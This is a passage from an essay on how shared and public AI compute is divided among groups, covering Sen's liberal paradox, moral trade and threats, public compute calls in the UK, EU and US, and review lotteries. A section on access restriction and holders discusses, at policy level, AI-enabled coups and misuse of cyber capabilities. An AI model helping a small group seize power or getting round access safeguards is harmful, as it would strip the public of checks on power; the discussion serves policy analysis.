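This criticism applies more to adapted versions than to joint policies. A version for language members that never mentions the clinic's treatment follows their preferences but may leave a patient without information he would want. The combined answer at least shows him that people disagree.

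Another objection concerns who chose the options. Mushkani uses the term "ontological flattening" for turning a contested idea into a fixed category that the people affected can't challenge. In one of his cases, 12 people rated how inclusive 60 locations on 20 streets were, and a model trained on these ratings scored around 45,000 street images. Someone who disputed a score could argue about the model's accuracy, but might have no way to argue that photographs don't show inclusiveness.

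The members' three answers to the patient have the same limitation. All the rules in this section choose among those answers, whether or not the language members would have described the choice that way. They might object to the word "remedy", or say that a chatbot should send such questions to an elder. Mushkani accepts that any AI system has to simplify, but he asks developers to explain their categories, record dissent and let the people affected revise the categories later. For the chatbot, this would mean recording that 40 members rejected the clinical answer and letting them add a fourth. Under Borda count, a fourth answer could also change which of the first three wins.

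## Uses that other parties object to, and access to restricted models

If the health and language members built separate chatbots instead of a joint one, neither group would have to accept the other's answers in its own chatbot, but each would still know what answers the other's chatbot was giving people. Many people think certain uses of AI are wrong wherever they happen, and separate shares of compute don't remove that objection.

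Suppose a public archive holds recordings of the language group's ceremonies. The audit group wants to use 60 of its 300 weekly GPU-hours to train a voice model on them and see how well a model can imitate someone from a few minutes of speech. It will delete the model afterwards and publish no voices. But the language group objects to any training on the recordings, even if it does no harm, so no safety measure can remove its objection.

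### Sen's liberal paradox

Objections like this make trouble for even very modest rights. The economist Amartya Sen, in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, published in 1970, took the example of whether you sleep on your back or your belly. He thought society should leave this to you even if a nosy majority has a view about it. He then considered rules that rank the options open to a society, and set three conditions:

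- the rule works whatever the parties happen to prefer;
- if every party prefers one option to another, the rule ranks it higher;
- at least two parties each have a right over at least one pair of options, meaning that the rule ranks those two as that party does.

Sen proved that no rule can meet all three conditions and always leave a best option. The ceremony study shows why. There are three options: nobody runs it, the audit group runs it, or the language group runs it.

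| Rank | Language group | Audit group |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody runs it | Language group runs it |
| Middle | Language group runs it | Audit group runs it |
| Worst | Audit group runs it | Nobody runs it |

The language group would rather do the work itself, with an elder present, than leave it to outsiders. The audit group would also most like the language group to do it, because fluent speakers can best judge the imitations. Each group has a right to decide whether to run the study on its own hours.

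1. The language group prefers "nobody" to running the study itself, so by its right "nobody" ranks above "language group".
2. The audit group prefers running the study to seeing it dropped, so by its right "audit group" ranks above "nobody".
3. Both groups prefer "language group" to "audit group", so that is how the rule must rank them.

The ranking goes round in a circle. Whichever option the operator picks, one of the conditions favours another.

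Geist's slides *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), named after Sen's article, give the general proof. If two parties have a right over the same pair of options, the rule fails if they disagree about that pair. If their pairs share one option, the circle has three steps, as here. If the pairs share no option, call the first party's pair *x* and *y* and the second party's *z* and *w*. Suppose the first party ranks the options *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* and the second ranks them *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Their rights put *x* above *y* and *z* above *w*. Both parties also prefer *y* to *z* and *w* to *x*, which completes a circle of four steps.

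Sen (1999) argues that taking account of the strength of people's preferences doesn't help here, although it does avoid Arrow's result. Even if the language group minds the study ten times as much as the audit group wants it, that is no reason to deny that the audit group's hours are its own, because a claim to decide one's own affairs doesn't depend on caring about them more than other people do.

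### Ways out

The operator could ignore preferences about other people's conduct. The language group's wish to keep outsiders away from the recordings concerns how the audit group uses its hours, so it would not count. The groups would then have no shared preference that the rule had to respect, and the audit group would run its study. Ignoring such preferences removes the paradox in general, because the circle arises only when parties care about each other's choices. But Geist points out that a ranking doesn't reveal the reasons for it, and what looks like nosiness may be concern about what happens next. The language group may fear that one successful study will lead to many more. Much of morality also concerns other people's conduct, and a rule that ignored all such preferences would treat opposition to cruel experiments as a matter of taste.

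Alternatively, parties could waive their rights, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974. The language group can't have its first choice, since the audit group will run the study if nobody else does. Given that, both groups prefer that the language group run it. They may not even need a contract, because once the language group has done the work and shared the results, the audit group has no reason to repeat it.

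Other deals do need a contract, which somebody has to enforce. In Sen's story, a prude and a lewd person have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd person enjoy it. The lewd person would enjoy reading it, but would get even more enjoyment from making the prude read it. Both would therefore sign a contract under which only the prude reads it. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), a blog discussion, objects that the state would then have to punish the lewd person for picking up the book a week later. A liberal state need not enforce every contract that people freely sign. At the cluster, holding the language group to a promise would mean making people process recordings they consider sacred. It would be easier to defend letting the group withdraw and forfeit some hours, which the operator could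 do.

A third approach, in the tradition of John Stuart Mill, limits rights to conduct that harms nobody else. If the study counts as harmful, nobody has a right to run it, including the audit group. Otherwise, both rights stand and the paradox remains. Much therefore depends on what counts as harm, and the language group may say that misusing a ceremony harms the community even if no speaker notices. *The impossibility of liberal rights in a diverse world* (2019) makes the broader point that people can all accept a protected private sphere and still disagree irreconcilably about which rights it includes.

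| Response | What gives way | Who runs the study |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore preferences about others' conduct | The groups' shared preference | Audit group |
| Let groups waive their rights | The language group's right to abstain | Language group |
| Limit rights to harmless conduct, and count the study as harmful | The audit group's right | Nobody |

Each response gives a different result, so the groups will probably also disagree about which response to choose. Sen thinks that neither liberty nor unanimous preference should always win, and that the balance should reflect the priorities people would endorse as citizens. He also distinguishes being in charge of a choice from getting the result one wants. An equal share of hours puts each group in charge of its own work, and is a sensible starting point for a shared cluster because the operator doesn't have to rule on whether the ceremonies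 are sacred, and a group that wants a different result can offer the others something in return.

### Moral trade

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord studies exchanges that are possible only because people's moral views differ. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice for something that matters more to them.

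Trade can work even between opponents. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity, but they agree to both give to Oxfam instead. The deal can work even if they disagree about how effective the campaigns are. If each thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other, each sees the two original gifts as worth a net $500 to their own cause. Sending the $2,000 to Oxfam is then better for both, as long as each thinks a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own cause.

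The language and audit groups could make a similar deal. Suppose the language group spends 60 hours a week on a tool that speaks in the voices of dead elders, and the audit group thinks it wrong to copy the voice of anyone who can't consent. Each group's contested project is worth 10 points to that group and −15 to the other. The best other use of the 60 hours is worth 6 points. Each group uses its own scale, and the language group's score comes first when scores are given in pairs.

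| | Audit group runs its study | Audit group stops |
|---|---|---|
| Language group builds its tool | −5, −5 | 10, −9 |
| Language group stops | −9, 10 | 6, 6 |

Each group gains 4 points by going ahead with its own project, whatever the other group does. But both end up at −5 if both go ahead, and at 6 if both stop. Agreeing to stop both projects therefore makes each group 11 points better off by its own values, without either having to change its mind about voices or ceremonies.

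The objections needn't be equally strong. If the audit group minded the voice tool by only 3 points, it would lose 4 points by stopping its own study and gain 3 from the voice tool being stopped, so it would refuse. The language group could then offer it 20 GPU-hours as well. If ordinary work is worth a tenth of a point per hour to each group, the audit group would gain 1 point overall and the language group would gain 9.

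People have tried to build markets for such deals. Before the 2000 and 2004 American elections, websites matched voters who wanted to swap votes across state lines, and a federal appeals court later held that honest, unpaid swaps were legal. In 2012 the site Repledge planned to pair donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. According to Ord, it closed before making any trades, probably because of unresolved questions about election law.

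### Checking that the other side has stopped

Trust is the main practical obstacle, because one party may be unable to check whether the other has kept an agreement. Someone who buys fruit can inspect it, but Victoria can't see what Paul eats for dinner. Similarly, a cluster's records show how many hours a group used, but not necessarily what was in its data. The audit group could hide its use of the recordings by renaming them or by running the study on a rented machine.

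Ord suggests that the parties check on each other and end the deal if either breaks it. In the example, a group that cheats gains 4 points in the first week, then loses 11 points every week after the other group finds out and resumes its own project. If each group always discovers cheating within a week, honesty is the better choice as long as the chance of the deal lasting another week is above 4/15, or about 27%. When the cluster is about to close, the chance falls below that and cheating becomes the better choice.

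The groups could also leave deposits that they forfeit if caught cheating. If cheating gains a group 4 points and the other side has only a one in four chance of noticing, the deposit must be worth more than 16 points to outweigh the gain. Character may matter too. Ord observes that someone who thinks breaking promises is simply wrong makes a safer partner than someone who judges acts purely by their consequences, who may have no reason to keep a bargain if nobody would know.

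It is harder to know what the other side would have done without the deal. If the audit group was about to drop its study anyway, the language group gives up its voice tool and gets nothing. The language group loses 4 points by giving up the tool and gains 15 by avoiding the study, so it should agree only if it thinks the chance that the study would otherwise have gone ahead is above 27%. Deposits can't help, because no record can show what would have happened. Short agreements between parties who know each other well are the least risky, since a group can say more reliably what it would have done this month than what it would have done next year.

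### Being paid to stop

If people are willing to pay to stop a project, others have a reason to start one so that they can be paid to stop. Ord gives the example of someone who starts eating meat hoping that a vegetarian will pay him to give it up. He doubts that this could make moral trade harmful overall, since people would stop offering to pay if they believed their offers were making things worse.

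That reply is less convincing when there are many objectors. A payment may stop one offensive study this month but encourage three more next month, and most of the burden of those may fall on other people. Each objector could then have good reason to pay, even though they would all be better off if nobody did.

A party can make a threat without anyone having made an offer. Suppose the audit group has no interest in the ceremonies but threatens to run the study unless the language group hands over 50 hours. The language group would lose 5 points by giving up the hours and 15 if the study went ahead, so it is tempted to agree. If it does, it ends up 5 points worse off than if the audit group had never had the idea. An honest trade would leave the language group better off than if the two groups had never spoken.

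If the audit group carried out the threat, it would give up the 6 points it could have earned with those hours, so the language group may reasonably suspect a bluff. The audit group can remove that doubt by committing in advance, for instance by signing a contract that obliges it to run the study if nobody meets its demand. A group with a firm reputation for never giving in to threats gives others little reason to threaten it, but it will lose the full 15 points whenever someone wrongly expects it to give in and then carries out the threat.

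The operator could refuse to register any deal about a project that a group proposed only after learning that another group objected to it. This would block crude threats, but groups might respond by listing offensive projects in their first plans, and the operator would again have to guess which ones they meant to run. A threat also worsens what the other side can expect if talks fail, so under Nash's rule it can get the threatening group a better deal even if the group never carries it out.

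### Trade and threats between value systems

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines how far trade could reconcile different moral views in a distant future with vastly more resources and AI far more capable than people. It presents a fairly optimistic view of trade itself. If most people want a pleasant society of a familiar kind and a minority wants as much happiness as possible, the majority could have our galaxy and the minority all the others, and both would get nearly everything they hoped for. Sometimes one use of resources can serve two views. For example, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could fund a society whose members have both.

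*Gains from Trade through Compromise*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a smaller example. Deep ecologists and people who want to reduce wild-animal suffering could fight for control, but both sides can expect to do better by choosing the ways of reducing suffering that interfere least with nature.

Such gains shrink when both sides value every extra unit of a resource as much as the last and want to use it in different ways. Forethought adds that people with similar views may have less to trade than people with dissimilar ones. Two people who care about worshipping different gods can't fund one temple that satisfies both, but either could trade with someone who cares mostly about the environment. At the cluster, the language group can be generous once it has its 300 hours, but two groups training rival models that could each use every available hour have much less to offer each other.

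Forethought argues that people with modest unmet needs may settle for meeting those needs, but that once they are very rich they may want everything that is left. Parties may therefore do well to bargain over compute while small amounts still make a large difference to them.

Threats could undo much of this. In Forethought's example, a person who doesn't care about animals threatens to mistreat many of them unless someone who does care hands over resources. Even a few executed threats could matter a great deal if bad outcomes take fewer resources to produce than good ones, or count for more. Suppose an hour spent carrying out threats does 20 times as much harm as an ordinary hour does good. If 5% of all hours go to threats, the harm (5 × 20 = 100) exceeds the good done by the other 95%. People with scruples may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources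 to people without scruples.

Forethought concludes that preventing such threats is worth considerable sacrifice, but says it has not studied the problem in depth. Very little public research exists, partly because writing about threats may teach people to make them. Forethought expects that very capable AI could make contracts reliable enough to overcome mistrust, but the same technology would presumably also help someone commit to a threat. It is also unclear whether every party would accept, and keep accepting, a legal system that banned threats, since some parties would expect to gain by making threats.

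### When the danger is physical

Like other contracts, moral trades protect only the parties to them. Ord accepts that a trade can make things worse by the standards of outsiders, though he thinks this would be outweighed if people of all views traded. That is a reasonable hope for disputes about ceremonies, but a poor safeguard against someone who wants a model's help to shut down a hospital's computers, because the patients take no part in the negotiation and can't undo the damage afterwards.

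Developers deal with this kind of danger by restricting access. In 2026 Anthropic offered one model under two names, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1, with different safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages and made its cyber features available to fewer users than the model itself. The language group could therefore transcribe its recordings with a system that won't help it find weaknesses in a power station.

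A developer can restrict access to a model by user, purpose or amount of use. Checking users' identity and past behavior puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Checking the purpose is more open to newcomers, but an attacker can describe an attack as a test, and a defender often has to do the same things as an attacker to find a fault. A cap on the amount of use can slow an attack on thousands of machines, but it does little when a single answer is enough to cause the harm.

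How strict access checks should be depends on how many attackers and defenders they keep out, and on how much damage each would cause or prevent. Suppose 990 defenders and 10 attackers apply for a cybersecurity feature, and the developer's checks admit 90% of the defenders and 10% of the attackers. The checks keep out nine attackers and 99 defenders, so they do more good than harm if one attacker would cause more damage than 11 defenders would prevent. That seems likely for a feature that can break into important systems and unlikely for one that explains common programming mistakes.

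The average doesn't show who the 99 are. If the developer admits only established security companies, nearly all of the 99 will be small organisations, including the audit group and perhaps a village clinic that runs its own server. The developer could instead accept a reference from a university or a hospital, or let newcomers start by testing isolated copies of systems. Both options take staff time, but they make it less likely that the people with the fewest resources also get the weakest defences.

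A company that holds the only copy of a model can decide alone who gets access to it, which is a problem when an applicant wants to examine the company's own products. If an audit group asks for deeper access to look for dangerous faults, the company may refuse because it fears misuse or because it fears the findings, and the group can't tell which. An appeal to someone outside the company would help, if that person can see the security evidence and order access. The company should give a reason for each refusal, though not always a full one, since a detailed list of warning signs would help attackers pass the screening. During the appeal, the group could use the less dangerous features.

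### One holder or several

The argument for limiting the strongest capabilities to a few holders is that each additional holder might misuse them or let someone steal them. If each of five holders independently has a 2% chance of causing serious misuse in a year, the chance that at least one does is 9.6%.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the main argument on the other side in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems can do the work of those soldiers and officials, a small group with exclusive access to the most capable systems may need almost nobody's consent. The paper therefore recommends giving several independent parties access to powerful capabilities, alongside rules on use and outside oversight. Forethought reaches a related conclusion from moral uncertainty. It argues that when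 only a few people hold power, it is less likely that any of them holds the right moral view, and everyone else has little to offer in trade.

These arguments concern different dangers, and the better policy depends on whether other holders can stop a misuse once it begins. With one holder, the chance of an unchecked misuse is 2%. With five, it is lower only if the other four would stop more than about four in five attempts. They may be able to stop that many attacks on computer networks, since defenders with the same model can find and repair the weaknesses an attack exploits. Rivals with comparable systems could also expose or resist an attempted coup. A second laboratory with the same capability can do much less about a dangerous virus once the first has released it. The case for several holders is therefore strong for cyber defence and for checks on political power, but weak for help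 with biological weapons.

The holders also need to be independent. Five companies that answer to one government, or that all rent chips from the same provider, could lose access on the same day, and they offer little protection against whoever controls the government or the chips. Five companies with different owners and values would watch each other more closely. They might also find it harder to agree on common safeguards, which is a real drawback if an attacker can request access from the least careful one.

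Some of the benefits don't require handing over the capability. An auditor can run agreed tests on a developer's premises and leave without a copy of the model, and a hospital can receive a list of its security weaknesses without the tool that found them. Such arrangements let outsiders scrutinise models and defend themselves at much lower risk, but do little to balance power, because the developer can end them whenever it likes.

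### Exclusions that every party could accept

Forethought warns that majority rule lets a majority ban things that it has little use for but a minority values highly. Developers and operators can do the same through their terms of use, even when they sincerely describe a ban as a safety measure. It helps to ask whether each group would accept the rule if it applied just as strictly to its own projects.

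| Exclusion | Health group | Language group | Audit group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into systems without the owner's permission | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Help with biological weapons | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Publishing a fault before the developer has had 90 days to fix it | Accepts | Accepts | Probably accepts |
| Ever publishing methods for tricking medical AI | Accepts | Indifferent | Rejects |
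| Training on ceremonial recordings | Indifferent | Accepts | Rejects |
| Applicants without an established institution | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |

The first two exclusions protect things that all three groups need, whatever else they value. They also rule out specific acts rather than kinds of people or points of view. The groups may still argue about borderline cases, such as whether research on an ordinary virus counts as help with a weapon, but those arguments will be largely about facts and risks.

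A 90-day delay on publishing gives clinics time to protect patients and still lets the audit group report what it found. A permanent ban also protects patients from copycats, but it spares the makers of faulty systems embarrassment. If a delay would achieve nearly all of the safety benefit, the audit group has good reason to suspect that the ban is permanent for someone else's convenience.

A ban that protects only the language group's ceremonies will look like favouritism. The groups could widen it to bar anyone from training on any community's private or sacred material without that community's consent. The wider rule would also protect the health group's patient records, so that group may support it. But if "community" includes companies, a developer could refuse consent and block the audit group's tests of its products. The groups would have to exempt tests of products already on sale,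 which would still leave the archive of ceremonies protected.

The last exclusion is the hardest to defend as it stands. Having an established institution is at best a rough sign that an applicant can keep a dangerous tool secure, and the health group meets that condition automatically. Requiring applicants to store the tool safely and answer for its use would serve the same purpose, and a small group could meet that requirement with some help. Operators of public clusters also need eligibility rules, even for projects that endanger nobody.

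## How public compute is awarded: review, priority and lotteries

Several governments run large public clusters and give researchers and companies free compute on them. Applicants ask for far more than is available, so officials have to decide who may apply, who scores the applications and what to do when there isn't enough compute for all the good ones.

### An application in the UK

Suppose the health group wants time on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that belongs to the UK's AI Research Resource. In the *AI open access call* (2026), which closed in July, the government offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on the machine. Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours, to use over six or twelve months, so the total could cover 160 of the smallest awards or five of the largest.

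Universities, companies, public bodies and other UK organisations could apply. The compute was free, but organisations outside academia, unlike universities, had to spend some of their own money on the project. In a small organisation's feasibility study, compute could make up at most 70% of the total cost. If the audit group is a small charity and wants £70,000 worth of compute for such a study, it must find at least another £30,000 for staff and software.

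UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, checks that each application is eligible and then sends it to other applicants for review. Each applicant rates up to five proposals from one to five stars, and UKRI automatically rejects the application of anyone who misses the deadline. There are four criteria:

- fit with the government's priority areas, and credible results;
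- ambition, novelty or an opportunity that wouldn't exist without the machine;
- previous use of GPUs, and evidence that the research now needs more of them;
- ethics and responsible research.

The *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* (2026) does not weight the criteria. Each reviewer gives an application one overall rating, so she decides how much novelty matters relative to fit with the priorities.

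An applicant might try to improve her chances by giving everyone else one star. To prevent this, UKRI puts reviewers in different pools from the applicants they review, according to its *AIRR access* (2025). Each pool has its own budget, so a harsh rating can't free any hours for the reviewer who gave it. But a reviewer who sincerely thinks work on a dying language is a poor use of a supercomputer can still give the language group two stars.

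UKRI then sorts the applications into three tiers. The top tier gets hours first and the middle tier gets what is left. If the applications in a tier request more hours than remain, UKRI can choose among them partly at random. The *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), a call from the previous November, used nearly the same criteria, but the government appointed independent experts to apply them.

The 2026 call prevents winners from saving their hours for later by setting usage quotas over the life of a project and ruling out long delays to the start date. On another route to the same resource, UKRI holds back the full award until a project has proved feasible, for example by using 10,000 GPU-hours. This limits how much compute a failing project can tie up, though the 2026 guidance has no procedure for passing a winner's unused hours to the next applicant. The government can also pause any project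 to make room for urgent national work.

Start-ups have a separate route through Sovereign AI, a government fund that invests in British AI companies. Each start-up can get up to 1 million GPU-hours. Sovereign AI's *Procurement* page lists the criteria as strategic relevance to UK capability, a path to growth, technical quality and a real need for the compute. The fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports that more than 200 applicants requested over 67 million GPU-hours in three months. Isambard-AI has 5,444 GPUs, according to the *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) notice, so it would need about 17 months to supply that many hours, even if it ran constantly and served nobody else. Some applicants may have requested more than they need, since the compute is free and they have little reason to ask for less than the limit.

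### Europe and the United States

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is an EU body that buys supercomputers together with member countries and gives away part of the computing time. Its *AI Factories Update* (2026) puts awards so far at about 145 million node-hours for 2,334 projects, an average of 62,000 each. A node is one of the many computers inside a supercomputer and may hold several GPUs. These figures count only the hours awarded, so they don't show how much time applicants wanted.

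EuroHPC combines a quality threshold with a queue. In EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications Access Mode* (2024), two independent experts scored each proposal from 0 to 5 on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on the quality of its work plan. A proposal needed at least 3 on each and at least 10 in total. Proposals that passed received computing time in order of arrival until none was left, so one with 15 points could receive none if an earlier one with 10 took the last of it.

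Award sizes were fixed, so the order in which proposals passed mattered even more on small machines. Leonardo, in Italy, had room for ten awards of 50,000 node-hours. But on Karolina, in Czechia, EuroHPC offered only 7,500 node-hours, the size of a single award, so the first proposal to pass took everything. Nobody could change the total after the award, and a project that couldn't use its hours because of a technical fault had to report this before its allocation period ended.

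The EuroHPC JU's newer *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) has similar criteria, awards compute hours in the order applications arrive and gives each project six months. Arrival order favours groups with staff who can write an application quickly, though it looks neutral. Unlike a fair-share queue, it also doesn't adjust for how much compute a group has already received.

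Companies can apply through separate routes. A start-up can get up to 50,000 GPU-hours through EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, again in order of arrival, with approval within four working days. Larger requests go through a fuller evaluation. Industrial projects may use up to 30% of EuroHPC's computing time, according to slides from EuroHPC JU (2025), and winners of certain EU start-up awards get priority without further evaluation.

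In the United States, the National AI Research Resource pilot offers compute from government machines and from 26 corporate and non-profit partners. Researchers, teachers, students, non-profits and some small businesses can use it. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) estimates its capacity at about 5,000 H100s, probably too few for the whole country's researchers. In its first call, in 2024, the pilot gave priority to projects on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" and considered others "secondarily".

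Nagar and Eaves also ask whom public compute should serve. A university that publishes a discovery can't charge everyone who benefits, so it struggles to pay for chips, while an American start-up can often raise private money. That is a good reason to give universities and charities priority. European governments also want domestic AI companies, and their programmes give start-ups a good deal of the computing time.

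### How the criteria rank the three groups

The health group would do well in the UK, where medical research is a priority area, and the audit group in the first American call, whose aims included testing AI systems and protecting them from attack. Endangered languages are on neither list. The language group could still apply in the UK under "AI for scientific discovery", which covers new algorithms, by presenting its project as a way to learn from very few recordings, but it would then be competing on the part of the project its members care about least.

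Reviewers can agree on every score and still disagree about which project should win. Suppose the operator of the 900-hour cluster scores each project out of 5. The language group scores highest on excellence because learning from scarce data is a hard technical problem, and the audit group scores highest on impact because so many people use the models it tests.

| Criterion | Health group | Language group | Audit group |
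|---|---|---|---|
| Excellence | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Impact | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| National priority | 5 | 3 | 3 |

If national priority has a weight of 60% and the other two criteria 20% each, the health group's total is 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.4. The next table shows the other totals.

| Criterion with a weight of 60% | Health group | Language group | Audit group |
|---|---|---|---|
| National priority | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
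| Excellence | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Impact | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

Moving the weight from national priority to excellence reverses the ranking, and moving it to impact puts the audit group first. With equal weights, the health and audit groups tie. Under thresholds like EuroHPC's, all three proposals pass and the earliest one submitted wins.

In the UK call, each reviewer in effect supplies her own weights. Three reviewers could agree about everything in the first table and each give a different group the most stars. Publishing the weights would let applicants see and object to them, but applicants could also tailor the wording of their proposals to them, and the weights could still be wrong. Even so, if the government intends national priority to decide most cases, it should say so, so that groups don't spend weeks on applications they were never likely to win.

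### Local justice

Hospitals, schools and draft boards were allocating burdens and scarce goods long before public compute existed. In *Local Justice* (1992), the political theorist Jon Elster studied the principles they used. He called these principles "local" because each belongs to a particular institution, unlike a theory of justice for society as a whole. A principle that works for allocating kidneys may not work for school places. A series of decisions that each seem fair can also leave the same group with nothing every time.

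Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, applies Elster's idea to AI systems that help allocate such goods. He notes that work on fair division usually gives everyone equal priority, while the institutions that allocate these goods spend most of their effort deciding who should have priority and why. He takes three principles from Elster.

- Greatest need: the sickest patients go first for a donated organ.
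- Best final outcome: a selective school takes the pupils who will be strongest when they leave, even if it adds little to what they could already do.
- Greatest gain: army medics treat the people whom treatment will help most, and leave those who will recover anyway and those they can't save.

For compute, suppose we could measure how well each group can do its work, from 0 to 100, with and without an award. The health group would go from 70 to 80, the language group from 10 to 30 and the audit group from 40 to 75. The language group has the greatest need, the health group has the best final outcome, and the audit group gains the most. (The single scale is itself an interpersonal comparison, and Das assumes one only to state the principles.)

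Das doesn't think any of the three is always best. Doctors often give organs to sicker patients even though healthier ones might live longer with them, because a society in which anyone might be abandoned is worse for everybody. The UK's compute criteria, by contrast, favour groups that are already well equipped, because they reward previous use of GPUs. No criterion favours a group simply because it is badly off. This is defensible for a supercomputer, which a beginner may waste, but less so if the government offers no smaller machine to learn on.

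Das asks four questions of any allocation system:

1. How does it define and measure a good outcome?
2. How does it predict what different recipients would do with the resource?
3. How does it find the best allocation within limits set by fairness?
4. What incentives does it create, and how could people manipulate it?

The UK call addresses the fourth question in detail, with separate pools and penalties for careless reviews. For the first, it lists criteria but gives no agreed way to combine them. For the second, it relies on reviewers' guesses. Software trained on past awards might predict better, but Das warns that such predictions are least reliable for kinds of people who rarely received help before. Few village-language projects have used a supercomputer, so the software would have few examples to learn from.

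Committees can also mistake money for merit. In Seattle in the 1960s, a committee that decided which kidney patients would get dialysis relied heavily on their economic status as a sign of their worth to society. A compute panel doesn't decide who lives, but if it asks about a project's path to growth, it can easily make the same mistake.

### Lotteries and the strength of claims

Elster's principles also include lotteries. In "Fairness" (1990), the philosopher John Broome gave an influential account of why a lottery can be fair. He distinguished a claim, which is a reason why a particular person is owed a good, from other reasons for giving it to her. If the audit group's work would protect millions of strangers, the operator has a reason to give the group hours but doesn't necessarily owe them to it.

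In Broome's view, fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. An operator can often do this by dividing GPU-hours among the claimants. But if three groups have equal claims to a single 600-hour block that can't be divided, two of them will get nothing. A lottery then gives each claim some weight, because each group has a chance of getting the block. Broome also held that fairness is only one consideration and that the good a resource would do may outweigh it.

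When claims are unequal, a weighted lottery can give each group a chance in proportion to its claim. If the health, language and audit groups have claims of 3, 2 and 1, their chances are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Someone still has to set these numbers, which is as contentious as setting the weights of criteria, but a mistake does less harm. If the operator swaps the first two claims by mistake, the health group's chance falls from 1/2 to 1/3. If the block went to the group with the strongest claim instead, the same mistake would reduce the health group's chance from 1 to 0.

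The drawback of a weighted lottery is that the group with the strongest claim loses half the time, which is hard to accept if the claims rest on urgent need. A doctor with one dose of medicine wouldn't give a mildly ill patient a one-in-six chance of getting it when another patient is dying.

Most of the criteria in the public calls, such as excellence and national priority, are reasons why an award would be good for the country, not claims in Broome's sense. Applicants are perhaps owed only equal consideration, as members of the public whose taxes paid for the machine. This supports a partial lottery, in which reviewers set a quality threshold and every proposal that passes it has the same chance.

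Even a simple draw gets complicated when requests differ in size. Suppose 600 hours remain, the health group wants 600, and the other two want 300 each. The operator draws names in random order and skips any request that no longer fits. If the health group is drawn first, it takes everything. Otherwise its request no longer fits, and the other two groups get 300 hours each. The health group therefore wins one time in three and each of the others two times in three. All three can expect 200 hours on average, so the rule is fairer to large projects than the odds of winning suggest.

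A group can again try to gain by splitting its request. The UK call does not limit how many applications one organisation can submit, although UKRI could presumably reject obvious duplicates. If the health group enters two requests for 300 hours, there are four tickets for two places. Its expected hours rise from 200 to 300, but its chance of getting the full 600 falls from 1/3 to 1/6. Using the scores it gave at the beginning (20 for 300 hours and 90 for 600), its expected score falls from 30 to about 28. A group that can use small amounts well would gain from splitting.

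### What reviewers can tell apart

How much useful information a lottery discards depends on how much reviewers have. Cole, Cole and Simon (1981), in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review*, had new reviewers assess 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already decided on. The new reviews would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions. They would have reversed half if the original decisions had been made by coin toss, so the reviewers had some useful information.

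In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers score 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health and found essentially no agreement about which were better. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the study tested whether reviewers can rank good applications, not whether they can recognise bad ones. Together, these studies support keeping the review but doubting fine distinctions among the top applications.

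A rough calculation shows when ratings leave real doubt about which of two proposals is better. Suppose each proposal gets five ratings, and ratings of the same proposal vary with a standard deviation of one star. If one proposal averages 3.8 stars and another 3.6, then with no other information, the chance that the first is really better is about 62%. If the averages are a full star apart, the chance is about 94%, and a lottery between the two would be plainly wasteful.

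The objection still has some force for the first pair, since 62% is better than 50%, but there are three replies to it. Small differences in score often come from reviewers' values, as with the three groups above, so the proposal with 3.8 stars may be better only by the values of whoever happened to review it. A shared prejudice is also worse than random error, because it makes the same kind of applicant lose every year. Finally, a lottery can produce information that a panel can't. Das mentions researchers who could work out which cities suited which refugee families because officials had earlier placed families at random. A funder that draws lots near the threshold can compare the winners with the losers a few years later and find out what an award changed.

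None of these replies would justify a lottery among all applicants. Such a lottery would also attract people with no serious plan, since entering would take almost no effort.

Several research funders already use partial lotteries. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used one for its Explorer grants since 2013. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany tried one alongside selection by a jury, the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots between proposals it can't otherwise choose between, and the British Academy uses a draw for its small research grants. Stafford (2026) also lists partial randomisation among funders' experiments in slides from the Research on Research Institute.

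Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants for the New Zealand grants in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Of those who answered, 63% accepted a lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it, but only 40% wanted one for other kinds of grant. Past winners were more supportive than past losers. This is decent evidence that scientists will accept a lottery for small, speculative projects. It is weak evidence about whether they would accept one for a 1.4-million-hour award that might decide whether a company succeeds or fails, or about whether lotteries lead to better research.

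A partial lottery also doesn't change the review score a proposal needs to qualify. If reviewers give the language group two stars because its project isn't a national priority, the group never enters the draw.

### Pooling compute across countries

Many countries can't afford a supercomputer useful for large AI models, and some have considered buying one together. Countries that share one have to agree on who decides how it is used.

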